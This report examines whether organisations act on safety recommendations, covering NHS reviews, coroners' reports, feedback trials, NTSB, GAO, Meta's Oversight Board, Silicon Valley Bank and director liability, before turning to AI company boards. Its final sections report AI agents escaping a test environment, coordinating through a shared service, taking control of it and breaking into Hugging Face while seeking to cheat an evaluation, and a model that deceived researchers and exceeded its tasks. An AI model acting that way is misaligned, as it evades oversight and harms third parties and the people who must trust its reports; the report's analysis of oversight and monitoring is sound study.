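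Hospitals also produce their own safety recommendations. Dash reports an estimate that English health service trusts carry out up to 3,000 safety investigations a year. If each produces 3.7 recommendations, the average in Lea and colleagues' review, that makes up to about 11,000 a year, not counting those from outside bodies.

Dash also argues that so many recommendations can do harm. Clinical staff move into supervisory jobs to check whether their colleagues are following them, and local boards can stop seeing safety as their responsibility. Her review finds that safety improved relatively little as safety bodies and inquiries multiplied. Care might have got worse without the recommendations, but the visible improvement is small given that at least £100 million was spent on government-sponsored reviews and inquiries.

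Dash proposed that a national board keep a single collection of recommendations, decide which deserve priority and, where appropriate, monitor whether they work. HSSIB's group had asked for a similar monitoring system. In reply to recommendations in HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*, the health department promised to design a national mechanism for tracking recommendations until hospitals carry them out. In a July 2026 letter to Parliament, Dash was still arguing for a simpler system that would give staff more time for patients.

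### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that may be unnatural or unexplained. A coroner who finds a danger that could kill someone else must by law report it to whoever may be able to remove it, such as a hospital, prison or government department. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Coroners issued 713 of these reports in 2024, up from 569 in 2023, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The Coroners' Society's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 654.

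The law sets no penalty for failing to reply, but the Chief Coroner, who leads the coroner service, publishes the names of recipients that have not replied. For almost the whole of 2024, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports with missing replies. Seven had gone to the Ministry of Justice, the department responsible for the law on coroners. The next three lists, each covering about six months, contain 12, 9 and 3 reports.

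By those numbers, only about 3% of reports seem to go without a full set of replies. But according to Patient Safety Learning, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, found no reply to 28% of the reports it had collected and only some of the expected replies to another 14%. The law firm TLT reports that 25.2% of replies were overdue on July 1, 2025, based on the tracker's data.

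The two sources probably count different things. The Chief Coroner lists a reply as missing only after the local coroner's office has confirmed that it is. The tracker's researchers seem to rely on what the judiciary has published online, so they would count a reply as missing if it was received but not published. The tracker's total also includes much older reports. The official figure is probably the better guide to recent behaviour, though it could omit missing replies that coroners' offices have not confirmed.

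Publishing the names of those who don't reply may have helped. The 25 reports from 2024 average about 13 every six months, so the number hardly changed at first and then dropped sharply. But the Chief Coroner has no other way to press those who still don't answer. According to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one reply, and two replies were more than two years late.

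Even a prompt reply may not lead to a change. Baker and colleagues (2023) studied 210 replies to coroners' reports about mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. According to the summary in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, organisations that replied poorly often gave general answers that did not address the coroner's concerns, cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation.

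HSSIB's report describes a family who faced this problem after their son died aged 22 months. The coroner wrote to six national bodies, and all replied. The family found the replies generic and felt that each body was passing responsibility to another. The family then learned that nobody had a way to challenge an inadequate reply.

A coroner cannot test a hospital's claim that it has already fixed the problem, or ask for a progress report. The Chief Coroner defends this limit by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators". That is reasonable, since a coroner who has investigated one death is poorly placed to supervise a hospital for years. But someone else then has to check what the hospital does, and at present usually nobody has that job. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* that there is little evidence on whether coroners' reports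 prevent deaths.

### Which failures a hospital board can cure

Unlike a coroner, a hospital's board still oversees the hospital after it has replied to a recommendation, and can question or replace the chief executive. This lets the board address some of the reasons recommendations fail, though none of the studies above tested whether hospitals become safer when boards use this power.

The easiest failure to fix is having nobody responsible for carrying out a recommendation. The board can refuse to accept a recommendation until one named executive is responsible for it. This works less well when the solution depends on an outside supplier or several organisations, though the board can still make an executive responsible for pressing the supplier or buying a different product.

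Boards cannot stop inquiries and regulators from writing more recommendations, but they can decide which to carry out first and which to refuse, and publish their reasons. A refusal from the board should carry more weight than one from the manager who would have to do the work. To make these decisions, directors need a list short enough to read. NHS Resolution, which handles compensation claims against the health service, tried a tool at ten trusts that showed 21 emergency care recommendations on a single screen. HSSIB reports that staff found it saved time and helped their boards oversee the work, but the evidence is a survey and interviews with people who had used the tool.

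A lack of money is harder for a board to fix. The board can ask what a recommendation will cost before accepting it, and can move funds from something less urgent, but it cannot spend money the hospital does not have. The English trust that had cut all its clinical governance posts was in that position. The honest course then is to record that the hospital has postponed the change for lack of money, and to tell its funders what danger remains.

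Directors don't need medical training to notice that an action plan consists of a poster and two staff meetings. They can send it back and ask what would prevent the accident if everyone forgot the training. They can't design a stronger fix themselves, and a hospital without specialists in equipment and working methods may struggle to find one. Boards can also make the problem worse by judging managers on the percentage of actions closed on time, which gives managers a reason to prefer actions they can finish quickly, and those are usually the weak ones.

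The lack of any check after a recommendation is closed is the failure that a board is best placed to correct, because it can order a check without waiting for a regulator or new law. The board has to pay for an independent person to inspect the work firsthand some months later. After the first wrong-lens operation, for example, a nurse from another department could have visited the operating room and counted the lenses.

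## What makes people act on safety advice they could ignore?

People are more likely to act on advice if it shows them how far they fall short of the best performers, tells them what to do about it and comes from someone they know. Randomised trials in health care support this, although the usual improvement is small. The evidence is weaker for harsher pressures such as publicity, budget cuts and lawsuits. It comes mainly from public bodies that track their own recommendations, a bank that failed with 31 unresolved warnings, and a few court cases.

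### Randomised trials of feedback

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often health professionals follow a standard and then shows them the result. A doctor might learn that she prescribes antibiotics for 40% of ordinary coughs, while the most careful doctors in her area do so for 15%. She can usually ignore the figure, so trials of this method come close to testing how people respond to findings they don't have to act on.

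The latest review of these trials is Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers and colleagues updated in 2026. It covers 292 randomised trials, with evidence up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of them, most often about prescribing or ordering tests.

In the 177 trials that allowed a direct comparison, the median improvement in the recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement, and another quarter showed an improvement of more than 8.6 points. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. That average equals one more patient in 16 receiving the recommended care, compared with one in 37 for the median.

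Feedback may not explain all of the improvement. More than half of the groups in these trials also received training, and the gains tended to be larger where researchers had added more kinds of help. The reviewers also judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

An earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials found a median improvement of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. The two reviews agree on most of the features associated with larger effects, but disagree on whether repetition is one of them.

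| Feature | Earlier review | 2026 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Larger effect with explicit targets and an action plan | Larger effect when feedback compares people with top performers or a benchmark, but not with the average |
| Action plan | Larger effect | Larger effect; no significant gain from having recipients help write the plan |
| Repetition | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
| Source | Larger effect if a supervisor or colleague delivers it | Larger effect if a local champion whom the recipient knows takes part |
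| Format | Larger effect if both spoken and written | Larger effect if interactive |
| Starting point | Larger effect if performance is poor | Larger effect if performance is poor |

The reversal on repetition shows that these findings are fragile. The reviewers compared trials that happened to use a feature with trials that did not, so other differences between the trials could explain the results. For example, researchers may have repeated their feedback mainly when the problem was stubborn, or doctors may have stopped reading the reports by the fifth one.

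A few trials randomly assigned different kinds of feedback. Their results support comparing people with their peers and designing feedback so that recipients can spot the most important problems and act on them. A safety committee could reasonably apply both lessons. But the trials mostly concerned decisions that a doctor makes hundreds of times, whereas many safety recommendations are for a single change, such as closing a route out of a sandbox. The trials also tested feedback to the people doing the work, not to the executives who decide what the work will be.

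### Three bodies that track their own advice

Three organisations publish unusually full records of what happened to their advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The NTSB and GAO cannot order anyone to follow their recommendations either.

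The latest figures come from NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| | NTSB | GAO | Oversight Board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must reply | The Secretary of Transportation, by law; the NTSB asks other recipients to reply | The head of the agency, by law | Meta |
| Deadline for the reply | 90 days | 180 days | 60 days, in public |
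| How the body classes the result | Open or closed, with an acceptable or unacceptable response | Open, partially addressed, implemented or closed without implementation | Seven categories, depending partly on published proof |
| Latest figure | Recipients took acceptable action on 113 of the 125 recommendations closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025 (90%) | Agencies had implemented 77% after five years | Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already did 74% by August 2025 |

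At the NTSB, staff assess each reply to a recommendation and draft a letter classifying it, which the board's members approve. The agency tracks each recommendation until it closes it, usually after several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. If the transport department or the Coast Guard fails to act on a recommendation and the NTSB gives up on it, the NTSB must explain the case to Congress in its annual report. There were seven such cases in 2025.

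NTSB investigators also get results without making a formal recommendation, and a count of formal recommendations would not include those results. After a streetcar derailed near Boston in October 2024, investigators could not determine why the operator had sped through a double-red signal, because the vehicle had no video recorders. They explained the value of recorders to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars in April 2025.

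GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025. Its staff generally check on old ones at least once a year and look for documents that show what the agency receiving the recommendation did. GAO also picks out the recommendations that most need senior officials' attention. That year it wrote about them to the heads of 31 departments and agencies and, for the first time, to some chief financial officers and chief information officers.

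The Oversight Board separates what Meta has done from what Meta says it has done. By August 2025, the Board had made 317 recommendations. It found published proof that Meta had fully implemented 60 and partly implemented 47. For another 47, Meta reported that it had done the work or already did it, but published no proof. Meta reported progress on 89, declined 46, and omitted or reframed 26.

According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, the Board also grades Meta's first replies, partly on whether they commit the company to action and give a concrete timeline. It sometimes tries to measure the effect of a change. After Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely "martyr"), the Board's data team found that widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so events in the news could explain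 part of the rise.

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, which limits the Board's independence. The money lasts through 2027, after which someone will need to renew it.

### Why nobody should rank the percentages

The NTSB's 90%, GAO's 77% and the Oversight Board's 74% measure different things, so they don't show that the NTSB gets the best results. The NTSB figure leaves out every recommendation that is still open. At the end of 2025, transport department agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations to which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. Those agencies had taken acceptable action on 36 of the 43 recommendations (84%) that the NTSB closed during the year. Including the 197 in the total lowers the share to 15%.

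The gap can be even wider for a single agency. The NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration in 2025, all after acceptable action. Yet a journalism centre found that the agency had acted on only five of 81, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The two counts may cover different periods, but the share acted on clearly depends more on which recommendations are included than on what the agency did that year.

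A stricter test changes the Oversight Board's figure just as much. Meta's rate is 19% if only published proof of full implementation counts, and 34% if partial implementation counts too. These numbers don't show whether Meta is less responsive than a federal agency, because GAO's 77% excludes work that is only in progress.

Time also matters. GAO's implementation rate was 70% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, but between those years GAO switched from checking recommendations after four years to checking them after five. If GAO counts back from the end of each year, both figures cover the same recommendations, made in fiscal 2020. The rise would then reflect the extra year agencies had to act, rather than a greater willingness to listen.

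The same percentage can mean two things even within one organisation. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) also gives 77% for its proposals since 2011 on duplicated or overlapping federal programmes, but that figure includes proposals to Congress and counts partial action. Congress and agencies had fully carried out 72% of these proposals.

The share of safety recommendations an organisation follows doesn't show how difficult or important they were. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of NTSB recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over 25 years either ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. A regulator could follow the other three-quarters and still leave the deadliest problems unaddressed. The share followed is most useful for comparing an organisation with its own past, as long as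 it is calculated the same way.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank examiners have far more power than any of these three bodies, yet banks still sometimes fail to fix the problems examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings on its safety and soundness when it failed after a run in March 2023. That was about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April.

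Federal Reserve examiners send a bank's directors written findings and mark the most serious as needing immediate attention. The bank has to respond with a plan and timetable for fixing each problem. The Federal Reserve can follow a finding with an enforceable order, though the finding itself is not one.

In November 2021, examiners criticised the bank's plans for coping with a sudden loss of deposits. In May 2022, they criticised its board's oversight, its risk management and its internal audit. That summer they lowered its rating and started to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to changes. They had not finished it when the bank failed.

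Executives had little reason to act quickly, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. When the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions, which reduced the reported exposure but not the actual risk. The review found that directors did not get adequate information about risks or hold executives accountable for managing them.

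The findings were also confidential, as they normally are in bank supervision, so investors and depositors could not press the bank to fix the problems. Examiners have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a warning about a bank's cash could cause the run they want to prevent. But secrecy makes it more important for the people who know about a problem to use their powers.

Closing all 31 findings might not have saved the bank. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk for years, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. The case does show that a bank can fail to change in time despite a long list of findings, a duty to respond and an enforcer with strong powers. It can't show how often supervision fails, because it is only one bank, and banks that fix their problems after a warning seldom make the news.

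### When directors can be liable

Directors have a personal reason to take safety advice seriously if ignoring it could get them sued. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed the leading American law on this question. It began with a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this.

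Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. Ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. If only the second counted, directors would be safer never asking about problems.

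Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) applied the rule to food safety. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that general briefings on operations were not enough.

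A Delaware judge took a similar view of Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Blue Bell's case had settled for $60 million.

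These are large sums, but neither court found the directors liable. The courts decided only that the allegations, if true, were serious enough for the case to continue. Most such claims fail before that point because shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness or a bad decision. Chancellor Allen thought the theory might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

Liability therefore pushes directors to hear safety recommendations more than to follow them. Shareholders can demand to see board minutes, and minutes that didn't mention the company's main danger helped the plaintiffs against Blue Bell. A board that discusses a recommendation and rejects it for a stated reason is much safer from liability, even if the reason turns out to be wrong.

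The Delaware cases also mostly concern companies that broke the law or ignored safety rules. Courts are much less willing to punish directors for taking a lawful business risk, and much of the advice AI companies receive is about things no law forbids. Laws like California's, which make companies follow their own published safety frameworks, could narrow that gap.

### Seven ways to give advice force

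A duty to reply makes it obvious when recipients say nothing, and obliges them to take a position. It produces replies, as the coroners' figures showed, but there is little evidence that it produces changes. In 2025, transport department agencies and the Coast Guard took acceptable action on 84% of the recommendations that the NTSB closed. Other recipients, most of whom had no legal duty to reply, did so on 94% (77 of 82). Regulators probably get harder recommendations, such as writing a new rule, so the duty is unlikely to have made them less responsive, but it did not make up for the difficulty.

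Deadlines stop people from postponing a decision indefinitely. But the 60-, 90- and 180-day deadlines in the three tracking systems cover the reply, not the work, which can take years. In hospital investigations, deadlines may even have encouraged quick, weak fixes. There is therefore little evidence that deadlines lead to good changes.

Naming an owner means that at least one person cannot assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. Trials support this indirectly. Cochrane found that feedback on an individual's own practice worked better than feedback on the team's. This was again a comparison between different trials, and being measured is not quite the same as being responsible for a task.

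The NTSB's work on the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, also suggests that safety advice is more likely to be acted on when someone clearly owns the decision. In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later the NTSB complained that many serious safety gaps remained, and Congress had left for its August break without finishing a bill to address them. Many more people had to agree on the later changes, but the urgent ones were also narrower, so clear ownership was not the only difference.

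Publication works by threatening reputations and by telling outsiders what to ask for. All three tracking systems use it, so it is hard to know what would happen without it. Missing replies to English coroners, whose chief names those who don't reply, have fallen. This is encouraging, but the numbers were small and there was no comparison group. Publicity also works only if it reaches people who care. Airline passengers and members of Congress notice a plane crash, but few Facebook users will check whether Meta has answered a recommendation about its reporting. There is moderate evidence that publication gets a response and weak evidence that it leads to lasting change.

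Advice can be hard to ignore, even for a recipient who disagrees with it, when the people who control the recipient's budget can act on it. By law, agencies must tell the congressional committees that set their budgets what they have done about GAO's recommendations. In July 2024, GAO gave congressional staff an analysis of whether the Navy could sensibly buy a seventh frigate while the first six were badly delayed. In March 2025, Congress cut the Navy's request by the price of one ship, about $1 billion. GAO counts this as a result of its work, though Congress may have had other reasons too.

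There is moderate evidence that tying executives' pay to safety also helps. Silicon Valley Bank's executives earned nothing extra for reducing risk, and the American hospital surveys linked better care to judging chief executives partly on quality. One bank and a correlation cannot settle the matter.

When a regulator can stop an activity until a safety problem is fixed, delay hurts the companies that have to act. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Grounded aircraft earn nothing, so the airlines had a strong reason to hurry, and they were flying the planes again within weeks. The NTSB, which cannot ground aircraft, later found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

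This is strong evidence that a stop order can produce a specific change that inspectors can check, but it doesn't show that the power works as well for vague or long-term problems. Stopping is also expensive, so the people who can order it may wait until after an accident, and executives will learn not to worry about a power that nobody uses.

An outside enforcer helps when insiders all benefit from delay, though the evidence is mixed. The Federal Reserve had ample legal power over Silicon Valley Bank but moved too slowly, and Delaware's courts acted only after people had died. Both enforcers depended on information from inside the organisation. The threat of enforcement may prevent many failures that never become public and so can't be counted. Its effect seems to depend on whether executives expect enforcement soon enough to affect their own plans.

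None of the seven pressures has good experimental evidence that it gets organisations to carry out safety recommendations. They also depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to pick the one with the best evidence and expect it to work alone. For example, a named owner with no budget can't do much, and an enforcer who never sees the reply can't judge it.

### Do targets and publicity breed box-ticking?

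Critics of these systems argue that people who know their actions are being counted will act to raise the count. There is plenty of support for this. Silicon Valley Bank improved its risk figure by changing a model. GAO aims to have 80% of its past recommendations implemented, and it could get closer to that target by making easier recommendations, though there is no sign that it does.

Even an accurate count of completed recommendations can include weak actions. The NTSB recommended that the pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator did so in March 2025, and the NTSB lists this among the year's achievements. The recommendation was complete once the bulletin appeared, whether or not any pipeline company changed what it did.

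A clearer example comes from Meta, which closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to study posts, and offered them the Meta Content Library instead. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta let qualified former users into the new tool within three weeks of applying. As proof, the board wanted a full list of the former users and how long each had waited, with at least 75% waiting three weeks or less.

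In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy. It described a new application website and other improvements, gave no figures for waiting times, and marked the recommendation "complete". Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page defines "complete" to include partial implementation in line with the company's own response. A reader who saw only the status would think the researchers had got what the Board asked for.

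The best reply to the critics is that outsiders can see Meta did not meet the Board's test because the Board wrote it down in advance. Otherwise they would have only Meta's word against the Board's. Meta's concern about privacy may have been genuine, but it could have published waiting times without naming anyone. The problem in this case was that Meta was being measured and also decided when it had finished.

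The feedback trials also give some reason to keep targets. Improvements tended to be larger when doctors were compared with a benchmark, so targets do not generally worsen the work being measured. But researchers mainly recorded the practices they were trying to improve, and would often have missed any neglect of other work. A doctor who prescribes fewer antibiotics because of a target might also spend less time on patients whose care nobody is measuring.

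The risk of box-ticking is a weak reason to stop tracking recommendations, because organisations can ignore advice even more easily when nobody keeps a record. An organisation can reduce box-ticking by having someone independent test, without warning, a few of the recommendations marked as complete. Managers can still prepare paperwork for every recommendation, but they can't know which changes the tester will check.

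## Has board review changed what AI companies do?

No public case clearly shows a board committee changing how a frontier AI company trains, tests or releases its models. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a finished model over safety, and Anthropic postponed a training run, but the available evidence suggests that executives, staff and outside events led to these decisions. The change most likely to have come from board review was in 2024, when OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive and other employees from the committee that oversees safety.

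### A four-part test

Board review deserves credit for a change if four things are true:

1. A finding or recommendation with a date reached the board or one of its committees.
2. The directors made a decision about it, and a record of that decision exists.
3. The company then changed what it does.
4. Without the directors, the company would probably have made the change later, in a weaker form or not at all.

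A date shows whether the directors heard about a problem before or after the company dealt with it. The second part excludes briefings at which directors asked for nothing. The third excludes new policies that don't change the work.

The fourth part is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without a committee. The best evidence would be a record of disagreement, such as minutes showing that executives wanted to launch in October and the directors made them wait until December. If a law, an existing company rule or a public scandal was already pushing executives towards the same change, the directors' contribution is much harder to detect.

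In the earlier example of a leaking sandbox, the committee would pass if it accepted the recommendation in July, the engineers closed the route in September, and the head of infrastructure had planned to leave it open until the following year.

AI companies publish almost nothing from their board meetings, so a case can fail this test simply because the evidence is secret. The board may still have made a difference that outsiders can't show.

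### OpenAI's 90-day review

In September 2024, OpenAI published the recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee's 90-day review under five headings and said it was adopting them.

| Area | What OpenAI announced | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent governance | A committee of directors without Altman or other employees, with a say over releases | OpenAI made the change, and two states later made it hard to undo |
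| Security | More separation of internal information, more round-the-clock security staff, continued investment | OpenAI set no public target, so outsiders can't check |
| Transparency | A search for more ways to share and explain safety work | OpenAI published a long incident report in 2026, but it was already publishing safety reports on its models before the review |
| Outside organisations | More independent testing and work with governments | Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face incident in 2026; OpenAI had reached its agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes by the time it published the recommendations |
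| A single safety framework | Clear criteria for launches, in a framework that the committee would approve | OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025; it is unclear whether the committee approved it |

The recommendation on governance nearly passes the test. The full board considered it, OpenAI announced the decision, and the committee's membership changed. Without the review, the old membership would probably have lasted longer. But a safety committee that included the chief executive was easy to criticize, so the board might have changed it anyway. The recommendation also changed only who oversees OpenAI's safety work, and the work itself is done the same way.

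Most of the other recommendations are too vague to trace. For example, OpenAI promised to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing, a promise that almost any new project would satisfy. OpenAI also published the recommendations without the findings behind them, so outsiders do not know which problems the committee was trying to solve.

The promise of a single framework was more specific, and progress was slow. In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its updated Preparedness Framework was still forthcoming. The update came out two months later, but in August 2026 Axios reported that most of the framework dated to 2023. By that account, the committee's most concrete recommendation about the company's daily work led more to a revision of the old rules than to a new system.

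The committee also reviewed the safety results for o1, a model OpenAI launched in September 2024, and the criteria for judging whether it was ready for launch. OpenAI did not report that the review changed the model or the launch. The directors may have found nothing to object to, or they may have seen the results too late to change much.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

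The New York Times reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives wanted the tests done quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the opening of the Times report. The two employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

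According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman is not deeply involved. The summary does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. In it, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replies that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognises that it needs to improve faster.

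There is no public evidence that the emails reached the Safety and Security Committee. If they did not, the directors can't be blamed for the reply. But the case shows a weakness in the arrangement, because a committee that gets its information from executives is least likely to hear about the warnings those executives have dismissed.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three later chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service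 offline and repaired it. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the technical report, that an OpenAI team saw the messages several times and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior. OpenAI admits only that it responded poorly to early signs and should have acted on some of them sooner. Either way, the information seems to have stopped well below the board.

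Even a well-informed committee might have been too slow. About 46 days passed between the team's observation in late May and the break-in. If the directors met every 13 weeks, the chance of a meeting in that period was only about 50%. They could have counted on hearing in time only if someone was required to tell them between meetings.

The two employees seem to have identified the right weakness. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. Even so, it suggests that acting on the emails might have prevented the break-in.

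### The committee's part in the response

Soon after the break-in, in its July 21 disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. The company was also regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems, and it planned to go over the finished review with the committee and management's Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the committee was overseeing the review.

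The directors knew about the incident by late July and kept receiving information. But on this account, the company chose the restrictions, and the committee heard about them and their effects. The directors may have asked for more, or for something different, but OpenAI has not published any request, objection or decision of theirs.

The technical report, published on August 26, names the committee only in the last paragraph of its action plan. That paragraph says the changes were subject to OpenAI's established safety governance processes and that the committee provides independent oversight. Elsewhere, the report describes the teams responding to the incident as reporting regularly to "executive leadership". The accompanying blog post does not mention the committee.

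The action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response, and it includes several strong actions. For example, risky code must now run in isolated sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also requires its monitors to cover every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model uses tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

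OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This expense helps explain why executives in a hurry might have resisted better monitoring in the spring, and it means the company made a real sacrifice after the break-in.

Other parts of the plan were unfinished. Under the heading "Changes made", it lists tools for stopping evaluations across the company and a framework for deciding which model behaviour staff must report to someone more senior, but the text beneath shows that OpenAI was still developing both. The new rules will also settle who can stop a run or approve its restart. They could fix the failure of late May, when staff saw a problem but it was not escalated. But the plan does not specify when anyone must tell the board.

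### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let outsiders study part of the incident. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared.

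METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not show whether the action plan succeeded. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the researchers' remit, as were the earlier incidents during training. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it.

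METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its frankness helps readers judge the report, but an investigator who needs an invitation is in a weaker position than one with a right of access.

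The investigation did produce one quick change. The researchers had planned a single visit, which ended on July 31. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out gaps in it, the company invited them back twice in August and gave them fuller records. OpenAI responded within about two weeks, with no public sign that its directors had to get involved.

The response to Hugging Face passes two parts of the test, because the committee received information and OpenAI changed its practices. There is no public record of a decision by the directors, and OpenAI would probably have made the changes without them. By July 21 the break-in was public and other companies were demanding answers, so executives had strong reasons to act whatever the committee thought.

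### The training pause and the shelved model

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

The two reasons the company gave were the break-in and a forthcoming model called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development of such a model until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

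OpenAI first published that framework in 2023, before the committee existed, so the company had a written commitment to slow down even if no director asked it to. Directors may have helped by making sure executives kept the commitment, which is useful when a delay costs money. But neither OpenAI's post of August 18 nor Axios' reports on the slowdown name the committee.

A second decision followed in September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. It did so after the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Gangwar (2026) described the cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI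 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The safety committee exists partly to stop releases like this one, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Altman or his delegate could have made the decision under the published framework, or the committee could have used its power to halt a release.

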